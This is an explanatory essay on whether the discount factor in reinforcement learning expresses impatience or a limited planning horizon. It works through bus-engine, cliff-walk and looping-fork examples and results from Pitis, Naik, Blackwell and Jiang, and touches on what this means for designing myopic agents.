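# Does a discount factor in reinforcement learning express time preference or a planning horizon, and what follows for myopic agents?

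## What a discount factor does and the two things it can stand for

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Many actions have benefits or harms that come later, so whoever sets up the learning must decide how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. They usually do this with a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that textbooks write as γ (gamma). A reward k steps away counts for its value multiplied by γ to the power k. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in two steps counts as 0.81 now.

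A discount factor can stand for two things. It can mean that the agent values later rewards less because they are later. It can also mean that the agent doesn't mind waiting but only looks a certain distance ahead. The two readings often predict the same choices, and much of the literature doesn't decide between them. Their predictions differ when someone gives the agent a better model of the world or more time to compute. Better foresight can make a short-sighted agent act for the far future, while an impatient agent may already have foreseen that future and given it little weight. Anyone who wants to build a "myopic" agent, one that doesn't try to influence the distant future, needs to know whether the agent is impatient or short-sighted.

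### A worn engine

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses a running example of a bus engine with either low or high mileage. Each period, a maintenance manager keeps the engine or replaces it. Keeping a low-mileage engine produces output worth 1 and leaves an even chance that the engine has high mileage next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine produces only 0.2, and its mileage stays high. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 and guarantees low mileage next period.

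The manager, who makes the decisions, is the agent. Usually the agent is a learning program, which has to discover these numbers by trial and error. The mileage is the state, keeping and replacing are the actions, and the output or cost of each period is the reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state, such as "keep at low mileage, replace at high". What happens next depends only on the present mileage and action, not on the engine's earlier history. A decision problem with this property is called a Markov decision process. Training often divides the interaction into episodes, adding up the reward and resetting at the end of each. Here an episode might be fifty periods with one bus.

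The manager's aim is to make the discounted sum of rewards as large as possible on average:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards one step away, two steps away and further. A value function gives, for each state, the average of this sum when the agent starts there and follows a given policy. Values have a convenient property, which the mathematician Richard Bellman built into the equation that bears his name. The best value obtainable from a state is the reward of the best action now, plus γ times the average value of the state that follows.

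With γ = 0.9, the best policy gives a value of about 5.34 at low mileage and 4.31 at high mileage. Keeping a worn engine for one more period is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 4.31, or about 4.08. Replacing it is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × 5.34, or about 4.31, so the manager should replace it. With the other numbers unchanged, replacing the engine is better only when γ is above 14/23, or roughly 0.61. A manager with γ = 0.5 therefore keeps the worn engine forever and collects 0.2 a period, although replacing worn engines would average 0.5 a period in the long run.

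### How far a discount factor reaches

Practitioners tend to think of γ as a number of steps, the effective horizon, which is 1/(1−γ). The table lists it with the half-life (the number of steps after which a reward counts for half) and two other quantities that follow from the same formula.

| γ | Effective horizon | Half-life | Weight of a reward at step 100 | Share of all weight beyond the effective horizon |
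|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | about 7 steps | about 0.00003 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | about 69 steps | about 0.37 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | about 693 steps | about 0.90 | 37% |

A small increase in the discount factor, from 0.9 to 0.99, multiplies its reach by ten. That reach is measured in steps rather than seconds, so a factor of 0.99 extends about a hundred seconds ahead for an agent that acts once a second and more than three months ahead for one that acts once a day.

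The effective horizon is the sum of the weights on rewards at each step, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). In *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) sets the standard exercise of finding the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step for ever, with γ = 0.9. The answer is 10, the same as the sum of ten undiscounted rewards of 1, but the agent still gives some weight to rewards more than ten steps ahead.

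That conclusion is wrong, and the last column of the table shows by how much. The weights from step n onwards add up to γⁿ/(1−γ), a fraction γⁿ of the total. When n is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), this fraction is 0.35 at γ = 0.9 and rises towards 1/e, about 0.37, as γ approaches 1. So for γ of 0.9 or above, more than a third of the total weight lies beyond the effective horizon. Covering 99% of the weight takes 44 steps at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999, which is between four and five effective horizons in each case.

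A planner with a fixed lookahead considers a set number of future steps and ignores everything after them. With a ten-step lookahead, the tenth reward counts as much as the first, and the eleventh counts for nothing. A discount factor of 0.9 instead shrinks later rewards gradually, and their weight never reaches zero. The difference may not matter much when rewards are ordinary and similar in size, but it matters a great deal when one distant reward is enormous. At γ = 0.9, a reward at step 100 outweighs an immediate reward of 1 if it is larger than about 38,000, whereas an agent with a ten-step lookahead would ignore it at any size. A modest γ is therefore a weak guarantee that an agent will ignore the far future, since a large enough distant reward can still change its choice.

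### Discounting as time preference

Economists have used the same formula since Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1937. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) traces how it became the standard model of choices over time. Samuelson's version gives a person's well-being k periods from now the weight (1/(1+ρ))ᵏ, where ρ (rho) is the discount rate, which economists also call the pure rate of time preference. If γ = 1/(1+ρ), the weights are the same as those in reinforcement learning.

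Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a sum, and he disavowed any connection with welfare. Tjalling Koopmans derived the formula from axioms in 1960. Rawat singles out two conditions behind that derivation. Preferences must depend on the delay between rewards and not on calendar dates, and a person must prefer an earlier reward to an otherwise equal later one. Together, these conditions imply exponential weights with a single factor strictly between 0 and 1. Frederick and colleagues point out that Koopmans did not argue that the model describes real people either, and they attribute its success largely to its simplicity and its similarity to compound interest. The formula can represent impatience, but it can't establish that an agent whose choices fit it is impatient.

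Frederick and colleagues distinguish time discounting from time preference. Time discounting covers any reason for caring less about a future consequence, including uncertainty about whether it will come and the chance that one's tastes will have changed. Time preference is only the preference for having utility now rather than later. In these terms, γ expresses time preference if the agent values a reward less because it comes later, even when the reward is certain and the agent fully foresees it.

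Older economists recognized that people can have reasons other than impatience to favor the present. John Rae, who began the study of the subject in 1834, remarked that sailors and soldiers are spendthrifts and that people live more frugally in healthy countries. Someone who may be dead next year has reason to spend now even if they are not impatient. Irving Fisher added in 1930 that a person who expects to be richer next year may want a dollar today because it does more for them while they are poor. To isolate pure time preference, we have to compare periods in which the person consumes equal amounts.

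Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, writing in 1889, thought that people picture their future wants incompletely and overlook some of them altogether. Arthur Pigou later blamed a defective "telescopic faculty", which makes future pleasures look smaller than they are. Early twentieth-century economists counted both as time preference. The narrower definition excludes them, because a person who misjudges the future is making a mistake and would presumably want to correct it, whereas an impatient person is not making a mistake. Böhm-Bawerk and Pigou were describing something close to the second reading of γ.

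### Discounting as a planning horizon

A planning horizon is how far ahead an agent considers the consequences of its choices, however much it would value them. For example, in 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon considered chess programs that search every continuation to a fixed depth. As Rawat recounts, Shannon estimated that searching to the end of the game would mean examining some 10¹²⁰ positions, so any real program has to stop early. A shallow search therefore reflects limited computing power and isn't evidence that the program prefers quick wins to slow ones.

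Shannon's design also scored each position at the edge of the search on such things as material and the safety of the king. The score stands in for the rest of the game, so the search still partly accounts for the distant future. A strict lookahead has no such score and ignores everything past its last step.

The bus manager is short-sighted in this strict sense if the manager counts every reward at full value but considers only the present period. Keeping the worn engine brings 0.2 and replacing it costs 0.5, so the manager keeps it. If the same manager considers two periods, keeping the engine brings 0.4, while replacing it and then running the new one brings −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the manager replaces it. The extra period of foresight changes the choice without changing what the manager wants. The manager with γ = 0.5 also keeps the worn engine, but does so after considering the whole endless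 future, because the later output is too small after discounting. The maintenance log would not distinguish the two managers, but a longer forecast would change only the first one's choice.

A designer can use γ much as Shannon used depth, as a soft limit on how much of the future the algorithm must consider. The factor the algorithm uses (the planning discount) can then differ from the factor people use to judge the resulting behaviour (the evaluation discount).

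### Breakdowns and finite sums

Textbooks often justify γ on other grounds. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999), a survey of planning under uncertainty, offers several. One, from finance, is that an early reward is worth more if the agent can invest it. That holds for money, but it is hard to see how it would hold for points in a game.

Their survival interpretation applies more widely. Suppose a robot has probability 1−γ of breaking down at each step, which ends the process. The probability that it is still running k steps from now is γᵏ, so a reward k steps away contributes γᵏ times its full value to the average total. The average undiscounted total therefore equals the discounted sum. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is literally the average number of steps at which the robot collects a reward before it breaks down. With a 1% chance of breakdown per step, that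 average is 100, and about 37 in every 100 robots reach step 100.

Such a robot values later rewards as much as early ones, and it may predict them accurately. It discounts because of a fact about the world, as Rae's sailors did, and if an engineer made it unbreakable it would have no reason to discount. Frederick and colleagues would call this time discounting without time preference. Designers can easily count the same hazard twice. If the robot's model of the world already includes the 1% chance of a breakdown, and the designer adds γ = 0.99 to allow for breakdowns, the combined factor is about 0.98 and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 50.

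There is also a mathematical reason to discount. Over an endless run, a policy that averages a reward of 0.5 per period and one that averages 0.2 both add up to infinity, so we can't rank them by their plain sums. If γ is below 1 and no reward is larger than R, no discounted sum exceeds R/(1−γ), so we can compare the policies by their discounted sums.

Discounting also makes the computation converge. The standard method, value iteration, starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly applies Bellman's equation to every state. David Blackwell proved in 1965 that each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Reducing the error to a hundredth of its starting size takes at most 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, but can take 4,603 at γ = 0.999. A designer short of computing time therefore has a reason to lower γ that is unrelated to anyone's preferences. Rawat notes that reinforcement learning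 researchers often treat γ as a tuning parameter for this sort of reason, while economists treat it as a basic fact about a person's preferences.

Discounting is optional. Boutilier and colleagues advise checking whether it is appropriate, and they describe alternatives. One can judge a policy by its average reward per step, which ranks an average of 0.5 above one of 0.2 without any γ. If the task ends for good once the agent reaches a goal, the sum of rewards may be finite without discounting.

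### What "myopic" can mean

At γ = 0, only the immediate reward has any weight, and it keeps its full weight. An agent that chooses each action only for its immediate reward has per-step myopia. The bus manager with γ = 0 never replaces an engine, because a replacement always costs money now and its benefits come only later.

An agent with episodic myopia cares about all the rewards in the current episode and none after it. Suppose the manager's episode lasts fifty periods and every reward in it counts at full value. By the arithmetic of the example, the manager replaces a worn engine in any of the first forty-nine periods and keeps it only in the fiftieth, because the return on a new engine would then come after the episode ends. For the first forty-nine periods, an observer would see someone who invests for the future. Both managers are myopic, but they have little else in common, because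 the second can plan as far ahead as the episode is long, which for some tasks is very far.

Both terms describe the agent, but they are easily confused with descriptions of its training. Myopic training gives no reward for later effects, while myopic cognition means that the trained agent gives them no weight in its own reasoning. A designer controls the training directly and hopes that it produces myopic cognition. It need not, because training selects for behaviour that scored well, and an agent may score well on immediate rewards for reasons that also lead it to act on later ones.

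### Rates and factors

The phrase "discount rate of zero" can also cause confusion. Some writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend) use it to mean γ = 0, where the agent gives no weight to anything later. Economists use it to mean ρ = 0. Since γ = 1/(1+ρ), this makes γ = 1, and the agent gives the distant future as much weight as the present. No finite ρ corresponds to γ = 0.

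This mistake is also common outside alignment. Rawat, writing for economists, describes a learning rule from animal psychology as the case γ = 0, "without discounting of future rewards", although the rule does not include future rewards. Boutilier and colleagues call γ a discount rate and work an example with a rate of 0.9. An economist who took this literally would compute a discount factor of 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 0.53, at which the bus manager stops replacing engines.

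## Two small decision problems that test whether the discount belongs to the goal

Changing γ should change the ranking of policies if γ is part of what an agent wants, but not if it is only a setting of the learning algorithm. Two small decision problems from 2019 test this, with seemingly opposite results. In one, a walker's preferences fit no fixed γ, and the discount is part of those preferences. In the other, an agent goes round a loop forever, and γ has no effect on how policies compare.

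### A walk beside a cliff

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, imagines an agent that walks along the side of a cliff forever. It can walk on a high, middle or low path, all parallel, and can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Each possible walk has a utility, a number for how good the whole walk is. Staying on the low path forever is worth 100, the high path 50, and the middle path 0.

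The agent can also wait and then go down to the low path without pausing again. Pitis assigns the utilities for waiting zero steps or one step, and the utilities for longer waits follow from his solution.

| Steps before the descent | Starting on the high path | Starting on the middle path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 70 |
| 2 | 55 | 61.25 |
| 3 | 52.5 | about 53.6 |
| The agent never descends | 50 | 0 |

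These preferences don't look irrational. The agent does best to go down at once, and the longer it waits the less it gets. But no fixed γ below 1 can reproduce them if the reward for each step depends only on the agent's path and action. Waiting one step on the high path and then descending is worth 60. That has to equal the reward for one step on the high path plus γ times 70, so the reward is 60 − 70γ. By the same reasoning, the reward for a step on the middle path is 70 − 80γ, which is larger by 10 − 10γ. An agent that stays on one path forever collects that path's reward at every step, and the discount weights add up to 1/(1−γ). Staying on the middle path forever must therefore be worth 10 more than staying on the high path, but the agent actually values it 50 less.

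The table shows why one γ can't work for both paths. Each step of waiting halves the gap between the walk's utility and 50 on the high path, but shrinks the gap between the utility and 0 by only an eighth on the middle path. The future jump therefore loses half its weight per step on the high path and an eighth on the middle path.

### What the axioms require

Pitis defends the walker's rationality with seven axioms for rational choice over time, which the cliff preferences satisfy. The axioms apply to prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a complete plan for what to do from there, considered before any chance outcomes are known.

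The first four axioms come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed:

- The agent can't prefer A to B and also B to A.
- If it doesn't prefer A to B, and doesn't prefer B to C, it doesn't prefer A to C.
- If it prefers A to B, it still does when someone mixes each of them with the same third option at the same odds.
- No option is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

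An agent that meets these conditions acts as if it gave every prospect a number and chose the lottery with the highest average.

The other three axioms concern time. The first requires that two plans be equally good if they differ only in situations that can never arise. The second, dynamic consistency, requires that if an agent prefers one plan to another for what follows its next action, it must still prefer that plan once it has acted, before it learns how the action turned out. The third, horizon continuity, requires that as n grows, the utility of following one plan for n steps and then switching to another must approach that of following the first plan forever.

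The discount comes from dynamic consistency. The agent has one set of utilities for later plans before it acts and another set afterwards. Both sets rank the plans in the same order and both obey expected utility. They can therefore differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit:

utility before the action = R + Γ × (average utility after the action)

This has the form of Bellman's equation. R, the shift in the zero point, serves as the reward, and Γ (capital gamma), the change of unit, serves as the discount. Both can depend on the state and the action. In the cliff problem, the utilities require Γ to be 0.5 for a step along the high path and 0.875 for a step along the middle one.

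The axioms also allow Γ to exceed 1 at some steps. Pitis varies the example so that an agent trying to stay on the high path slips down to the middle path half the time, and he sets Γ at 1.2 for each attempt. If the agent descends at once after slipping, which is worth 80, the utility U of trying to stay up satisfies U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The total stays finite because the chance of still being on the high path halves at each step, so the later utility of staying up is multiplied by only 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 each time.

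Earlier derivations of the same equation, by Meyer in 1976 and Epstein in 1983, capped the factor at 1. They assumed that every conceivable sequence of steps has a bounded utility. Pitis thinks this is too strict because it includes impossible sequences. For example, a chess program doesn't need to assign a utility to playing the same opening move forever.

This is the strongest case for treating the discount as part of the goal. Γ comes from the agent's preferences, just as the reward does, and changing Γ without changing the rewards can change which plans the agent prefers. But Γ isn't time preference in the narrow sense. It differs between the high path and the middle path even though a step takes equally long on both, so it can't measure a dislike of delay alone.

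Horizon continuity also assumes some of what we might have wanted the axioms to prove. Pitis describes it as a mild version of impatience. Suppose a bus manager cares only about average output over the endless future. Always replacing worn engines averages 0.5 per period. Replacing them for n periods and then keeping a worn engine forever averages 0.2, even if n is a million. This perfectly patient manager violates the axiom because the utility doesn't approach 0.5 as n grows. The axioms therefore exclude from the start an agent with no long-run discounting.

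### The same best plan at any fixed discount

Pitis proves that a fixed γ can still represent the agent's best plan. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one set of rewards makes that plan optimal and gives it the right value in every state. He calls the resulting decision problem the "optimizing MDP" (Markov decision process). The reward for an action is the utility of taking it and then following the best plan, minus γ times the average utility of the best plan from the next state.

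| Action | Utility if the agent then follows the best plan | Reward at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the high path | 60 | −3 |
| Jump from high to middle | 70 | −2 |
| Stay on the middle path | 70 | −2 |
| Jump from middle to low | 80 | −10 |
| Stay on the low path | 100 | 10 |

At γ = 0 there is nothing to subtract, so the reward for each action is the utility in the second column. An agent with per-step myopia then jumps from the high path because 70 is more than 60, and jumps again because 80 is more than 70. It ends up on the low path, just as a far-sighted planner would, because the rewards now account for all the later consequences. Even if an agent follows its best plan, an observer can't infer its γ from its behaviour without knowing its rewards.

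The equivalence covers only the best plan. Suppose the agent starts on the high path and its planner doesn't consider the second jump. It compares staying on the high path forever with jumping to the middle path and staying there. Under Pitis's R and Γ, these are worth 50 and −2, so it should stay. In the optimizing MDP with γ = 0.9, they are worth −30 and −20, so the agent jumps to the least preferred path. Pitis shows that the error depends on how far the agent falls short of the best plan, but he warns that the optimizing MDP may reverse preferences among inferior plans. In large problems, where agents seldom find the best plan, a designer can't count on the two descriptions leading to the same behaviour.

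### Goals with more than one discount

A second difficulty for a fixed γ arises when an agent has several goals. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) uses a different set of axioms to prove that a reward that depends only on the present state and action can't in general combine goals with different discount factors.

Two people share a stream of rewards, and an agent gives their views equal weight. One person discounts by a factor of 0.5 per step and the other by 0.9. A reward's average weight falls by 30% over the first step of delay, but by only about 10% from step 10 to step 11, because the impatient person gives almost no weight to rewards that far away. If the agent can have a reward of 1 at step 10 or 1.25 at step 11, it plans to wait for the larger one. But if it recalculates at step 10, treating that step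 as the present, the larger reward is worth only 1.25 × 0.7 = 0.875, so it abandons its plan and takes the 1.

The same problem arises in economics. Jackson and Yariv, in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that when people's time preferences differ at all, any efficient way of combining them is inconsistent over time unless one person's preferences decide the outcome. In their laboratory experiments, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of a group favoured the present, and fewer than 2% chose consistently over time.

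The agent can avoid the reversal if its reward depends on a record of how much each person's weight has fallen since the start. By step 10 the impatient person's weight is about 0.001 and the patient person's is about 0.35, so the agent waits as planned. But from then on, the impatient person has almost no influence over what the agent does.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, build agents that can use any discount weights that don't increase with delay. One of their main examples is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1, the first step of delay halves a reward's weight, while the step from 9 to 10 reduces it by only an eleventh. Exponential weights are the only ones that shrink by the same fraction with each step of delay. An agent with any other weights needs to track how much time has passed to carry out the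 plan it made at the start, because the best action in a given state can depend on the elapsed time.

An earlier method by Fedus and colleagues used hyperbolic weights without a clock, which in effect restarts the discount at every step. Moghimi and colleagues compared this kind of agent with one that keeps to its original plan, on 50 Atari games with three runs per game. The agent that kept to its plan did better in 39 of them, with a median improvement of 18%. It also kept a considerable lead over an agent that could see the time but still restarted its discount. All of these agents used the same hyperbolic discount, so the experiment is evidence for keeping to a plan but doesn't test whether hyperbolic discounting is a good goal to give an agent. On endless tasks, the usual proof of convergence fails because the extra hyperbolic discount for each further step of delay shrinks towards zero,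 so Moghimi and colleagues switch to ordinary exponential discounting after a certain point.

### An endless choice between +1 and +2

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) uses a problem in which no choice is irreversible. The agent chooses at only one state, a fork. Going left gives a reward of +1 immediately, and going right gives a reward of +2 later. Both routes lead back to the fork, and the agent repeats the loop forever.

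The diagram's caption places the +2 "after five time steps". If both loops take five steps and the +2 arrives on the fifth, going left averages 0.2 per step and going right averages 0.4. This result depends on the assumed length, because a left loop of only two steps would average 0.5 and going left would be the better policy.

At the fork, the +2 is four steps further away than the +1, so its discounted value is 2γ⁴. Both loops bring the agent back at the same time, so the rewards after that are the same either way. The agent therefore prefers right when 2γ⁴ exceeds 1, or when γ is above about 0.84. If "after five time steps" instead means a weight of γ⁵, and the loops are still equally long, the switching point is about 0.87.

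An agent with γ = 0.8 always goes left. An agent that doesn't discount but looks only four steps ahead also goes left, because the +2 is beyond its lookahead. Looking one step further changes only the second agent's choice, as with the two bus managers. Even if the designer picked 0.8 only to speed up learning, the agent that maximises this discounted sum behaves as if it were impatient.

### Why γ cancels when we average over time

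The second result concerns how we judge a whole policy. Suppose we average the discounted value over the states the policy visits, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. Call this average V and the policy's average reward per step r.

By Bellman's equation, the value of any state is the reward there plus γ times the average value of the next state. We now average both sides over the states the policy visits. The left side becomes V. The rewards on the right average to r. The values of the next states average to V again, because if we pick a random moment in an endless run, the moment after it is just as random. So:

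V = r + γV, and therefore V = r/(1−γ)

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so changing γ rescales all the averages together, and the policy with the highest average reward always ranks first. Naik and colleagues point out that the same holds for any discount weights that depend only on delay and have a finite sum. Hyperbolic weights of the form 1/(1 + kt) don't qualify, since their sum is infinite.

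The table applies both ways of judging to the two five-step loops.

| γ | Value at the fork, always left | Value at the fork, always right | Average over visited states, always left | Average over visited states, always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.49 | 1.22 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.44 | 3.20 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 20.4 | 39.2 | 20 | 40 |

Averaged over visited states, going right is always worth exactly twice as much as going left. At the fork, however, going left is worth more at discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. The results differ because the average also includes the four other states in each loop, with the same weight as the fork. An agent in the right loop gets closer to the +2 with every step, but it chooses between the loops only at the fork, where the +2 is farthest away.

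Common learning algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the discounted value of each action in the present state and usually take the action with the highest estimate, which is called acting greedily. They work from the fork columns of the table and don't maximise the average over visited states. γ therefore affects what these algorithms do, even though it can't change how policies rank under the average. Naik and colleagues conclude that γ is more than a tuning parameter for these algorithms, because changing it changes the problem they solve.

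The averaging step isn't neutral about time preference, because it gives equal weight to the agent's prospects at every moment of an endless life. An agent that prefers earlier rewards would reject this weighting, since at the fork it cares less about its later moments. The derivation therefore shows that anyone who judges a policy by its whole run has already set time preference aside and can't bring it back by adjusting γ. It doesn't prove that time preference is incoherent.

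### Why large problems need a single score

Richard Sutton (one of Naik's co-authors) and Andrew Barto use this derivation in their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, to argue against discounting in continuing tasks, which never break into episodes. Their argument is strongest for problems with too many states to list in a table. A program then relies on function approximation, representing its policy with a compact formula, such as a neural network, that usually can't express every policy.

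With a table that has a separate entry for each state, some policy is best in every state, and the program can look for it. With function approximation, there may be no such policy. For example, a robot that can't tell two corridors apart must turn the same way in both, even if turning left is better in one and turning right in the other. Each policy then has the higher discounted value from some states and the lower from others, so we can't say which is better until we decide how much each state counts.

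Naik and colleagues consider different ways to weight states when scoring a policy. If each state is weighted by how often the policy visits it, γ cancels and policies are ranked by average reward. As γ approaches 1, the ranking is also by average reward, whatever the weights. If only the starting state counts, γ still affects the score, but they object that an agent that runs forever may never return to that state. They recommend maximising average reward directly.

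### Above a critical discount

In the loop problem, an agent goes right for every γ above 0.84, whether γ is 0.85 or 0.9999. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every decision problem with finitely many states and actions has a threshold like this, above which a single policy is optimal for every γ below 1. Such a policy is now called Blackwell-optimal, and it also has the highest possible average reward. For the worn bus engine, the threshold is 14/23, or about 0.61.

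Below the threshold, the optimal policy may change several times as γ rises. Smallwood showed in 1966 that the range of γ from 0 to 1 divides into finitely many intervals, with one policy optimal throughout each, as Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) recount in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. The same policy can reappear in separate intervals, so raising γ slightly doesn't always bring the agent closer to the best long-run behaviour.

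Blackwell's theorem is the clearest support for the planning-horizon reading. Above the threshold, the exact value of γ doesn't change the best policy, because γ only has to be high enough for the agent to take account of the consequences that matter. But the threshold depends on the problem. If both loops in the Naik example took 100 steps, with the +2 still on the last, the agent would need a γ above about 0.993. With 1,000 steps it would need about 0.9993. An agent with γ = 0.99 would choose the better loop in the original example but the worse one in both longer versions.

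A designer rarely knows the threshold in advance. It is hard to find even with a complete model of the problem, and simply choosing a γ very close to 1 has costs. Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning with a range of discounts on a small navigation task whose threshold was about 0.83. Lower discounts led to worse policies and higher ones to slower learning, while a value near the threshold gave good results quickly. (A low γ can also protect a planner whose model is wrong, which is a separate reason to choose one.)

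### The case for counting from the start

The title of the paper by Naik and colleagues overstates their case. We can score every policy by its discounted value, averaged over the states where the agent might start. Dewanto and Gallagher give this as the standard objective for a family of discounted methods that adjust a policy's parameters directly. Because each policy gets a single score, policies can be ranked even with function approximation. For an agent that starts at the fork, this objective ranks going left first whenever γ is below 0.84, so γ is part of the goal here. Naik and colleagues know about this objective. They object that it suits continuing tasks badly, which is a weaker claim than saying no objective exists.

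Whether they are right about that depends on the task. Suppose the agent starts at the fork and has a 20% chance of breaking down for good after each step. It collects the +1 for certain if it goes left, but has only a 41% chance of lasting until the +2 if it goes right. Going right is then worth 0.82 on the first loop, so the agent should go left even if it is perfectly patient. Dewanto and Gallagher call this kind of discount inherent, because it describes the task, and they put real time preference in the same category. The start deserves its special status here, because at the start the agent has more steps ahead of it than it can expect to complete. However, a fixed γ no longer matches the risk of breaking down if the agent's own actions affect that risk.

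They call a discount artificial when the designer adds it to a task that has none. For such tasks they lean toward average reward, although they grant that discounting makes the mathematics easier and the estimates less noisy. They also note that researchers usually report the undiscounted total from test episodes, even for agents trained with a γ below 1. In the terms used earlier, the planning discount is below 1 and the evaluation discount is 1, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that γ represents what the researchers want.

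Average reward also relies on demanding assumptions. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, share the objections to discounting in continuing tasks, but explain that average-reward learning methods typically need every state to be reachable from every other under some policy. Jin, Gummadi and colleagues (2024) add that existing methods with guarantees on how much data they need also require knowing the problem's mixing time, roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop mattering. The designer usually knows neither this number nor Blackwell's threshold. Researchers have built average-reward versions of large-scale algorithms, such as *RVI-SAC* (2024), but Naik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward*, still describes the approach as under-studied.

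The cliff violates the reachability condition, because the walker can't climb back up. A walker who descends now and one who descends after a million steps have the same average reward, since both spend the rest of an endless walk on the low path. Pitis's walker values an immediate descent from the high path at 70 and one delayed by a single step at 60. Average reward can't represent that preference, because no finite delay changes the average. The loop problem doesn't reveal this limitation, because the agent keeps returning to the fork and any mistake it repeats there lowers the average.

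## A planner that does better by looking less far ahead than its task requires

The walker beside the cliff and the agent at the fork know exactly where each action leads. Most planners have to estimate this from experience, and their estimates are partly wrong. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that such a planner can do better at its own task if it plans with a lower γ than the task specifies. This benefit is separate from saving computing time, and it appears even when the planner can work out a long plan perfectly.

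### A manager misled by two observations

Suppose that replacing a bus engine costs 2 instead of 0.5, and that the bus company values the results with γ = 0.9. The best policy is now to keep a worn engine forever, which is worth 2. But the manager, who doesn't know how quickly engines wear, watches a low-mileage engine for two periods, sees no wear, and concludes that engines never wear out. The true chance of wear is one half per period, so a manager will be misled this way a quarter of the time.

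In the mistaken model, a new engine produces 1 in every period forever, which is worth 10 at γ = 0.9. Replacing a worn engine therefore seems worth −2 + 0.9 × 10 = 7, so the manager replaces it. In reality the new engine soon wears out and the manager pays again, so this policy is worth only about −1.4 starting from a worn engine. If the manager had planned with γ = 0.5, replacement would have looked worth −2 + 0.5 × 2 = −1, against 0.4 for keeping the engine, and the manager would have correctly kept it despite using the same wrong model.

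The company's γ of 0.9 is the evaluation discount. The manager's γ of 0.5 is the planning discount, which Jiang and colleagues call the guidance discount factor.

The planning loss measures how much worse the planner's policy is than the best policy for the real world under the evaluation discount. The planner gets its policy by treating its estimated model as true and using its planning discount. Both policies are then valued in the real world with the evaluation discount, and the loss is the difference in value at the state where that difference is largest. The misled manager's loss is about 3.4 with a planning discount of 0.9, and zero with any planning discount below about 0.73.

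A low planning discount can also cause the mistake. When a replacement costs just 0.5, only the manager who plans with γ = 0.5 goes wrong, by never replacing an engine. So we need a reason to expect low discounts to help on average when data are scarce.

### Why a low discount leaves fewer candidate policies

Jiang and colleagues compare the problem to overfitting in statistics. A very flexible curve can pass through every point in a small data set and still predict new points badly, because it has fitted the noise. Similarly, a planner that can choose among many policies may pick one that suits the errors in its model. A planner with fewer policies to choose from has fewer ways to do this.

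Flexibility here means the number of policies that would be optimal under at least one possible set of action effects, with the rewards held fixed. At γ = 0 there is only one (barring ties), the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state, regardless of where the actions lead. As γ rises, the set can gain policies but never loses any. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 possible policies. For γ close enough to 1, at least 256 of them are in the set, provided that the best available reward is lower in some states than in others.

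The proof that the set never loses a policy uses self-loops, which are transitions from a state back to itself. If a policy is optimal in some world at γ = 0.9, we can build a slower copy of that world in which the agent collects its usual reward at each step but has a 10 in 11 chance of staying where it is, whatever it does. Every policy's value in the slower world at γ = 0.99 is exactly ten times its value in the original at γ = 0.9, so the same policy is optimal.

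We can slow any world down by adding pauses, but the argument doesn't work in reverse. To match a patient agent with a less patient one, we would have to speed a world up, and there may be no pauses to remove. The proof for γ near 1 shows what the less patient agent misses. For almost any policy, we can imagine a world where the policy's actions take the agent permanently to the highest-reward state, and all other actions take it permanently to a worse one. A patient enough agent would follow that policy even if it gave up immediate reward at every state along the way.

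The count holds only for fixed rewards. Jiang and colleagues note that if the rewards could vary, every policy could be optimal at every γ. This fits Pitis's proof that suitable rewards can give a planner the same best policy at any fixed discount. A low γ therefore restricts a planner only when its rewards don't already account for later consequences.

### Two sources of loss

The count enters a bound on the planning loss. Let γₑ be the evaluation discount, γ the planning discount and R the largest possible reward. The planner knows the rewards and has seen the result of each action in each state n times. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ:

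planning loss ≤ R(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAN/δ) / 2n)

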